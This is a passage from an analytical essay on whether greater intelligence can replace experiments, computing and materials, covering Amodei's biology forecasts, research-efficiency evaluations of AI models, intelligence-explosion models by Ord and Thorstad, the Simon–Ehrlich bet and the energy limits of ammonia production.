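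Other explanations fit the frames at least as well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to assume that there was an unseen object some 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. It would also see no sign that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the force changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall. titotal finally reveals that the example pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

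People found the evidence elsewhere. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, using balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance enclosed to keep out drafts. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit drifts from Newton's predictions by about a hundredth of a degree per century, a discrepancy that general relativity explains.

Yudkowsky's claim is easier to defend if "considering" a theory means only listing it. A machine that lists every short mathematical theory will eventually reach general relativity, because Einstein's equations are quite short. But to use a theory, an AI needs some reason to trust it over the others on the list, and three frames don't provide one. titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did, given the same experimental results.

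### Why thought alone cannot choose between theories

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one theory, so it cannot show which is true. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 2, 4 might expect 8 next, because each number doubles, or 7, because the steps grow by one. They need to see the fourth number to rule out one of these patterns, however long they think about the first three.

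In probability theory, the odds between two theories after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by how much more likely the observation is under one theory than under the other. If it is equally likely under both, the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. An AI may start with more accurate odds than a human because it can better judge which theories are simple or consistent with the rest of science. To improve those odds further, it needs an observation that is more likely under one theory than under the other.

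Finding such an observation takes intelligence. Einstein calculated that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice the Newtonian value. Astronomers therefore knew what to measure, but they had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to measure it.

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that slow and costly tests would limit a superintelligence for the same reason. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, after others had built a large enough collider. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, also notes that even a brilliant idea for a drug must go through days or weeks of synthesis, weeks or months of toxicity tests, and then years of clinical trials. He makes an exception for purely digital work, where tests can run at computer speed.

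He supports the argument with a model in which intelligence is the probability of choosing the best available hypothesis to test, rather than a random one. Every test takes the same time, whoever runs it. An AI that chooses well 90 per cent of the time is then at most nine times as fast as a researcher who does so 10 per cent of the time. When each test takes 100 times as long, even an AI that always chooses the best hypothesis needs about 95 times as long to finish.

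The model mostly illustrates Luuk's assumptions. Its AI cannot shorten a test, run several at once or replace one with reasoning, all of which Kelly's critics expect a superintelligence to do. The ceiling of nine also depends on the assumption that human researchers choose well 10 per cent of the time. If they chose well only 1 per cent of the time, the ceiling would be 90.

### Amodei's middle position

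Amodei guesses that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They would direct human assistants and use laboratory robots, so they would do much of the work that Kelly contrasts with thinking. Amodei rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little because data and society limit the speed of progress.

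The limits he lists, from the speed of the outside world to physical law, each matter more for some tasks than others, so the returns to intelligence also vary by task.

He expects high returns in biology because he thinks roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as a better microscope or a way to edit genes. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy trial and error. This pattern could also arise because successful researchers get better laboratories and more money. He believes many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large group of AIs could pursue them at the same time.

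He also thinks people could have made many of them years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

The CRISPR example is not clear-cut, because the discovery depended on experiments. In 1987 biologists had found only a strange repeated pattern in a bacterium's DNA. An experiment published in 2007 showed that such patterns help bacteria resist viruses, and further experiments showed how the system cuts DNA. A cleverer biologist might have guessed the answer much sooner, but would still have needed some of these experiments to confirm it.

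Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. More AIs can run more projects in parallel, but no amount of intelligence can remove the need for each project to run some experiments in sequence.

In his view, even clinical trials could go faster, because much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months might have been enough.

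Amodei has not revised his main argument since 2024. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his definition of powerful AI, including the warning that the physical world's response time may limit it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) adds that such AI is likely if present trends continue for another year or two. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) reports that in November he still thought AI could fit a century of medical progress into a decade. He added that "all we have are early results", and that experiments and trials would still take time.

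His dates have become less definite. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, quotes one recent video in which he expects cancer, Alzheimer's and heart disease to be relics of the past in less than a decade, and another in which he says five, ten or fifteen years. If powerful AI arrives in a year or two and then needs the 5 to 10 years he gave in 2024, the total is 6 to 12 years, so his latest range is slightly wider at both ends.

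### People and organisations

Some of the waiting is for people and organisations to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI could transform society, but they expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI capabilities improve. They cite the prediction of a "compressed" century as an example of the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

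This is a little unfair to Amodei, who counts laws and habits among his limits and doubts that they will ever disappear completely. The disagreement is over how long they will last. Kapoor and colleagues state their view as a founding thesis of a new research organisation that will study these bottlenecks, so they don't yet offer a measurement that could settle the question.

*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) also uses medicine as its example. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs while clinical trials still take years, and the paper asks whether people can redesign the trials. A government can change the rules for trials without any scientific discovery, though it cannot change how fast a cell divides. If Amodei is right about the Covid vaccines, seven of the nine months were a delay caused by rules rather than biology. An AI could propose a better system of trials,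 but officials would have to adopt it, and doctors and patients would have to trust it.

### How many experiments a better thinker can skip

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a superintelligence would need some experiments, but they disagree about how many. Kelly expects defeating death would take many generations of experiments on living organisms. Amodei thinks new treatments might need only "a few tries". *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand.

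Such a saving is possible in the right conditions. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 genes causes a disease, and that switching it off in a cell removes the fault. Switching off one gene at a time would take about 500 experiments on average. With the same equipment and more thought, a researcher could switch off half of the remaining suspects each time and need only ten experiments, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

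If all 1,000 genes are equally suspect, even the most intelligent researcher needs at least about ten experiments on average, because each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list. A smarter researcher could need fewer only by using existing knowledge to work out which genes are more likely. If earlier papers already contain strong evidence for one gene, a single experiment might be enough.

The calculation assumes that the true cause is on the list. Nobody can write a complete list for ageing, because ageing may involve many interacting processes and some that biologists haven't discovered. Researchers would need experiments to find the candidates before they could start to eliminate them, and no formula gives the number of experiments needed. Human scientists also already use methods like the halving plan, rather than testing their ideas one at a time in random order. Where their plans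 are good, even a much better thinker can skip few of their experiments.

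## How much time, computing and experiment better thinking saves

Suppose a project takes ten years, and researchers spend four of them thinking and six running trials. If an AI did the thinking ten times as fast, the project would take 6.4 years. If it thought infinitely fast, the project would still take six years, which is less than five months sooner. To finish much sooner, the AI must also need fewer trials. If the infinitely fast AI also made better choices and so needed only half as many trials, the project would take three years.

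Faster thinking alone cannot shorten this project by more than 40 per cent. The time that better choices can save depends on how many of the trials were unnecessary, which is hard to know in advance. Kelly expects most of the six years to remain, while Amodei expects AI to remove a large part of them. AI research is a good place to look for evidence because its experiments are computer programs, many of which run in hours and produce exact scores.

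### Whether researchers can replace computing

AI companies need researchers to think of improvements and computing power to test them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and a firm responds by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and those below 1 are complements. At zero, the firm needs them in a fixed proportion, like left and right shoes.

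The difference matters enormously if AI makes research labour abundant. Suppose a company starts with one unit of labour (*L*) and one of computing (*C*), which matter equally, and gets one unit of research output. In the standard formula, output is (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, output is √(*CL*). If computing stays the same and labour grows, the results are:

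| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 30.25 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers don't quite double the output, and no further number of them ever would.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in computing per employee with changes in wages and the price of computing, and got an elasticity of 2.58. If that estimate is right, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing quite easily.

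They then allowed for the growing size of AI models. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company may need experiments nearly as large as its most advanced models. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments each company could run, instead of counting raw computing, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

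The same history supports both answers, depending on whether we measure the price of computing or the price of a full-sized experiment. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, as firms do when one input can replace another. But models grew so fast that the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they had no good replacement for it.

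The data cannot settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which is that the company used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the elasticities if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both elasticities could be wrong.

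Nobody seems to have produced a better number since. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies randomly assign some teams more researchers and others more computing. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also finds the evidence mixed, because nobody knows how well small experiments can predict what works at the largest scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes in its model that research tasks are complements, and leaves a full account of computing's role in research to later work.

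### Choosing better experiments

Whitfill and Wu treat all research labour as equal in quality. A better researcher might need fewer experiments to get the same result, even if adding many ordinary researchers would not reduce the number needed. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this directly in *TasteVal* on eight AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts.

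The AI under test designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same second AI wrote the code in every run, so differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding AI and the same limit on computing time. The researchers used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

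If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that an AI reached in 20, the AI counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If that ratio carried over to the ten-year project, its six years of trials would take about 2.6 years. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

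Thinking for longer also seemed to make a given model more efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) or the current experiment had finished. The model began to write down what result it expected and when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38 per cent and its costs by 53 per cent, although the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes zero.

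An AI can also save researchers from running an experiment by predicting its result. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments from the same attempt, and asked them to predict the scores. They compared the models' errors with those of a crude guess, that each score will equal the last one, and those of a perfect forecaster, which would still make some errors because training a model involves chance. Recent models had closed about half the gap between the crude guess and the perfect forecaster. If the trend continues, later models will close 90 per cent of it by about October 2030.

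TasteVal is the best direct evidence that good thinking can replace experiments, but its tasks favour this kind of saving. Scoring usually took less than ten minutes and had little random error, whereas problems in advanced AI research rarely come with such a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and no experts tried the harder versions.

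The models also improved more in how quickly they reached a good result than in how good their final results were. The quality of their final results, compared with the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Among 540 of the models' final submissions, Jaffe and Sherburn found many new combinations and some modifications of existing methods, but no components new to the literature. The human experts invented no new components either, so this doesn't show a weakness peculiar to AI. The tasks may not require new components.

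TasteVal gives every researcher a problem to solve, but real scientists also have to choose one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Humans agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals for this test, so it measures agreement with experts rather than the ability to pick the proposal that would turn out better.

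A good experimenter also has to keep learning from earlier results. Jaffe and Sherburn found that older models, such as OpenAI's o1, often struggled to improve much on their first solution and usually just adjusted its settings. Recent models are better at this. Claude Fable 5.1 improved its result after the first 30 hours of computing in 43 per cent of attempts, compared with 21 per cent for the older GPT-5.

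Models are still worse than the experts at judging whether a result is meaningful. The strongest human experts first measured how much their scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Present systems can therefore save a lot of experiments when they have a quick, reliable score to measure their progress, but they are less dependable when they have to judge results for themselves. Later models may well overcome this weakness, since it comes from a lack of skill rather than a lack of data.

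### Getting more from the same computing

Over the longer run, the clearest sign that ideas can replace computing is algorithmic progress. Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing each year. How much less is uncertain:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly two to six times a year.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of six times, but its range runs from no improvement to fifty times.
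- Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year, which partly differ because some cover only the first stage of training.

Even by the estimate of a threefold gain each year, better methods would let a developer get the same result after four years with 1/81 of the original computing, nearly 99 per cent less.

Researchers might not have been able to make this progress with a fixed supply of computing. As methods improved, companies were also increasing the computing used to train their largest models four- or fivefold each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contains evidence that this growth may explain most of the measured progress, because some methods save far more computing in large models than in small ones.

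Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model, in which an AI's capability equals its training computing multiplied by the smaller of that computing and the quality of its algorithms. If computing stays at 10, raising the quality of the algorithms from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but further improvement does nothing until the company gets more computing. Real AI is unlikely to be so rigid, and researchers might have found different methods if they had expected computing to stay scarce. Even so, past progress is weaker evidence than it seems of what thought could achieve with today's computers.

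### Proteins and patients

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding AI, shows how much laboratory work a good prediction can replace. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2022, after about half a century of such work, biologists had put fewer than 200,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, their public archive. That year DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, far more than anyone could have measured in the laboratory. Some of the predictions are unreliable, and biologists still measure structures when they need fine detail or when a protein changes shape.

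AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on about 170,000 that researchers had already measured. Once those experiments were done, the AI made many later ones of the same kind unnecessary. AI might save similar work in other fields that already have a large, consistent archive of data, but in a field without one, people or robots would have to build it first.

A protein's shape also reveals little about what a drug will do to a patient. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose both the protein to target and the molecule, and the company had a candidate drug in about 18 months, a step that usually takes several years. Results from the first trial in people with the disease took almost four more years.

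That trial gave 71 patients either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. At the highest dose, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while it fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is promising, but the groups were small, and large trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year. If the AI had found the molecule instantly, the company would have had these results in under four years instead of a little over five.

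Some of that wait came from safety tests, approvals and the search for patients rather than from biology, and better rules or more money could shorten parts of it. AI could also save time by choosing drugs that are less likely to fail. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of such drugs had passed the first phase of trials, which mainly checks safety, well above the usual rate. In the second phase, which checks whether a drug works, about 40 per cent passed, much the same as for other drugs. Although the samples were small, the results fit the idea that AI had become good at designing molecules but not yet much better at predicting which ones would cure people.

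### How short a round of self-improvement can be

A self-improving AI would repeat the cycle of thinking and testing many times, so a small delay in each round could matter a great deal. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that researchers have neglected the generation time, which is how long one round takes.

His simplest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and AIs running on them then take over the work of improving them. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, as in Chalmers's later version.

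Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months, or four years in total. In that time the AIs achieve five doublings, a 32-fold gain, rather than infinite speed. Engineers who kept to one doubling every two years would have achieved a fourfold gain.

If each doubling takes a minimum time, speed no longer becomes infinite, but it still grows fast. After the fourth year, the AIs double their speed four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase. By the tenth year, they would have made 29 doublings and become more than 500 million times faster, if nothing else stopped them.

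Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold. The generation time must shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and capability must grow past every limit over those rounds. A generation time that approaches zero isn't enough by itself. If the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total eventually exceeds any number of years, so the rounds are never all complete.

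The size of each improvement hardly affects whether an AI's capability would reach infinity by a finite date. An AI that gained a single point each round would do so if its rounds shortened quickly enough, but one that became a million times more capable every three months never would. This is hard to see in most models of self-improvement because they treat growth as continuous, as if each gain immediately began to produce the next.

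Ord thinks the time between generations of AI is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign its software tools in seconds, but it would soon run out of gains unless it also improved the model. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this wait by improving an existing model or making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

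*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) points out that an AI developing chips that use a new physical effect has to test the effect, and the test lasts as long as the physical process does. Simulating the effect would often take even longer, because the computer has to calculate what happens in finer detail than the effect itself.

Growth might also stop at a ceiling. Ord lists ceilings set by chips, algorithms, the supply of matter and energy, and the nature of intelligence itself, plus two that an AI might reach sooner. The AI's training data may lack the information it needs for some skills, especially those that people can't put into words. Flaws in the first AI could also halt growth before it reached any other ceiling.

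He thinks it quite plausible that progress will start at a steady human pace, then accelerate as AI shortens each round. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth would settle at a much faster but steady rate, and finally level off. Growth never becomes infinite in this scenario, but he warns that it could still be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, people would have to adjust to a decade of progress every year.

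### Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves

Solomonoff's example assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks such forecasts go wrong by assuming this. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, but denies that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was many times more intelligent than people.

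Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later one takes longer to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they got fewer than one. Chips kept improving at about the same rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

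Solomonoff's AIs become twice as fast with each doubling of computer speed. If each doubling also takes twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes two years and progress never accelerates. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the doublings take 2 years, 3 years, 4½ years and so on, and progress slows down even though the AIs keep getting faster.

The main reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but the number of AI researchers could grow faster than the difficulty. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Whether this growth outpaces the difficulty depends on the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If the return is above 1, each doubling of efficiency supplies more researchers than the next doubling needs.

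Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research in three areas of AI. If extra researchers didn't get in each other's way, each doubling would take about 11 per cent less time than the one before at a return of 1.2, and 28 per cent less at 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI did all the research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

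This is a good answer to the claim that diminishing returns must prevent an explosion, because returns in AI software may be higher than in drugs or chips. However, the estimates rest on limited data, and the calculation assumes that returns stay high and nothing else slows progress. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough figure of 1 for the return on all research inputs together, which is on the border between progress speeding up and slowing down.

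The calculation is also a weaker answer to Thorstad's other main objection, that a single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If an AI eliminates nine-tenths of the time a process takes but can't speed up the rest, the process becomes only ten times as fast. Computing for experiments could be such a bottleneck. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of elasticity is right, a lack of computers for testing ideas would still limit progress even with a billion extra AI researchers.

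Thorstad's argument from performance is less convincing. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains at chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, and infers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. But Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Nobody knows which scale better reflects the ability to design an AI. Thorstad is right, though, that faster chips alone do not show that intelligence is growing exponentially.

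He also warns against extending a curve just because it fits the past. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth and found that the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people. Growth had slowed decades earlier because of factors the curve left out.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether the feedback is strong enough yet. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about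 9 per cent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4.

Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise as AI takes over more of the research. Their calculation leaves out the saving from better-chosen experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn include this saving, a laboratory in which AI does all the research passes the threshold under most of the assumptions they consider plausible. If a third of the budget still goes to human researchers, the laboratory passes only under the more favourable assumptions, and never when experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

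## How far knowledge can replace materials and energy

A laboratory where AI does all the research still needs chips, copper and electricity. Some economists and physicists think shortages of such things are really shortages of knowledge, because people who knew more could find new sources, use less or switch to something else. If they are right, a much greater intelligence could overcome most material limits.

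### The ultimate resource

In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the economist Julian Simon argued that the ultimate resource is human ingenuity. People want copper for what it does, such as carrying telephone calls. When it becomes expensive, they have a reason to look for more ore or to replace the copper wire with glass fibre. Simon wrote, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Missing Link in the Resource Equation*, that supplies of natural resources are "not finite in any economic sense".

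In APS's *Resources and Population*, Simon accepts that the idea of a fixed stock that shrinks with use makes perfect sense. But he measures economic scarcity by price, and by that measure resources had become less scarce every decade. According to Econlib, he also compared resources to a line, which is finite only if both its ends are marked. Nobody can mark the end of our resources, since people might one day use those of other planets. McDonagh, who defends Simon against the economist Herman Daly, adds that we can't know what uses future inventors will find for materials that are worthless today.

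These are good reasons to distrust anyone who predicts the date a resource will run out, but they don't show that resources are infinite. A resource can have a limit that nobody has found, and the speed of light limits how much of the universe people could reach by any given date.

Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, argues more generally that people with the right knowledge could perform any possible task. He proposes to state the laws of nature in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. He calls a task possible if those laws set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it. He reasons that if an obstacle would remain whatever anyone knew, the statement that it must remain would itself be a law of nature, so the task would be impossible. Any other obstacle is "parochial", meaning that people lack the knowledge or wealth to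 overcome it. His most extreme example, which *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* discusses, is a home in deep space made from the thin hydrogen found there.

Much of this argument's strength comes from its definitions. It divides all tasks into the forbidden and the achievable, but doesn't show which group a cure for ageing belongs to. It also treats a lack of wealth as a minor, local difficulty, although a shortage of materials and energy is itself a lack of wealth. A more useful version, which Eliason quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". Under this version, a task can be achievable with one amount of energy but forbidden with less. Deutsch gives the example of turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a larger mass *M* of gold, which takes at least (*M* − *m*)*c*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light. Better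 knowledge can bring the energy needed closer to this minimum, but not below it.

### The limits to growth and a bet on five metals

The opposing tradition starts from how much of a material exists. In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), Donella Meadows and her colleagues used a computer model to argue that population and industry could not keep growing for ever on a finite planet. Steady growth in use exhausts even a huge stock quickly. A stock that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use lasts only about 116 years if use grows by 3 per cent a year. If the stock turns out to be ten times as large, it lasts about 193 years. Simon would reply that people won't keep increasing their use of a material as its price rises.

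The biologist Paul Ehrlich agreed with the pessimists, and in 1980 he accepted a bet with Simon. As Meadows describes the offer, Simon's opponents could pick any resource and any future date. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose 1990 and five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten), and put $200 on each metal. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by then, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay.

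All five metals became cheaper, although the world's population grew by 850 million in the meantime, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives the real fall in prices as 36 per cent. The cheque was more than 36 per cent of the original $1,000 because, after a decade of inflation, that sum was equivalent to about $1,600, and 36 per cent of $1,600 is $576.

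Simon was partly lucky, because the bet began when metal prices were unusually high. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980 if the bet had ended a year earlier. It also finds that each man would have won about half the time when each metal is checked separately in each decade since 1900. For the whole basket of metals, Ehrlich would have won in about 62 per cent of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. Metal prices swing with wars, recessions and building booms, which can easily hide a slow trend over ten years.

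Longer periods favour Simon, but they don't remove the problem. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that Simon would clearly have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900. But by 2024 only copper and nickel were still cheaper than in 1900, largely because China's demand for metals and the war in Ukraine had raised prices.

The best evidence for Simon is that the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel, according to Our World in Data, yet their prices have changed little. Knowledge is part of the reason. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in the copper price during the 1980s to a new method of extraction. But tin became cheaper largely because an international agreement that had propped up its price collapsed in 1985.

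Prices also don't reflect some kinds of scarcity. A critic quoted in Simon's article complains that economists treat free goods as infinitely supplied. Nobody has to buy the atmosphere before releasing carbon dioxide into it, so no market price showed that its capacity to absorb the gas without warming was running out.

### Nitrogen from the air

Nitrogen fertiliser is one of the clearest cases in which knowledge removed a material limit. In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in his *Address of the President before the British Association* that the world would run short of wheat. By his figures, the number of people who lived on bread had risen from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million. They needed 2,324 million bushels of wheat a year, but the last harvest had produced only 1,921 million. Stocks from earlier years had covered most of the difference, and little suitable new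 land was left.

Farmers could grow more on the same land with nitrate fertiliser, but most of it came from deposits in Chile, which Crookes expected to run out within decades. The Spectator compared his speech to an earlier "sensational" prediction, the economist William Jevons's 1865 warning of a coal famine. But Crookes also said that "it is the chemist who must come to the rescue", by making fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air.

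Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, so the raw material was never scarce, but its atoms are bound tightly in pairs, and most plants can't use them in that form. According to AIChE's *Introduction to Ammonia Production*, two chemists found a way to turn nitrogen into ammonia in the year of Crookes's speech, but it took a great deal of energy. In 1909 Fritz Haber and Robert Le Rossignol demonstrated a better way, and Carl Bosch's team at the company BASF had a factory running by 1913, after thousands of tests to find a cheap catalyst.

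The process passes nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron at more than 100 times atmospheric pressure:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The iron speeds up the reaction without being consumed. Only part of the gas reacts on each pass, so the plant removes the ammonia and sends the rest through again. IFA (2023), the fertiliser industry's association, notes that every plant still has the same basic layout. Fertiliser made this way helps feed about half the world's people.

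The shortage of nitrate was therefore an apparent limit, but two hard limits remain. One is that the chemical equation fixes how much ammonia the gases can yield. Deutsch uses this reaction as an example, noting that no catalyst can get three molecules of ammonia from one of nitrogen and three of hydrogen, because there aren't enough atoms.

The other hard limit is energy. The reaction itself gives out heat, but separating hydrogen from water or natural gas takes a lot of energy. A tonne of ammonia releases roughly 19 gigajoules when it burns back into nitrogen and water. Anyone who could make it from air and water with much less energy could burn it, make it again and have energy left over, which would be a perpetual motion machine.

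IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) shows how close engineers have come to this minimum:

| Ammonia plants | Energy per tonne (gigajoules) |
|---|---|
| 1960s designs | Over 60 |
| Newest designs in 2007 | 28 |
| Thermodynamic limit | About 19 |

Engineers had closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the 1960s designs and the limit. Even a perfect designer could save only another 9 gigajoules per tonne, or about a third of what the best plants use. Fertiliser production uses little more than 1 per cent of the world's energy, so a perfect process would hardly change the total.

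IFA (2009) wrote that modern plants were "rapidly approaching" the theoretical minimum energy use, but the average plant is much further from it. According to Ammonia Industry's *Ammonia technology portfolio*, the world average fell only from 37.5 gigajoules per tonne in 2003 to 36 in 2014. At that rate, it would take nearly 60 more years to reach 28. Engineers already know how to build better plants, but according to Cardiff University's *NH3 Explainer* (2023), a plant typically lasts about 50 years, and owners are slow to scrap one that works. More intelligence would do little to speed up replacement unless it made new plants much cheaper.

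Farmers may still be able to get round the energy limit by growing food with less ammonia. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers spread. If better timing or better plants let them take up nearly all of it, the world could grow the same food with about half the fertiliser. This would save more energy than making ammonia with perfect efficiency.

### What physics allows an engine

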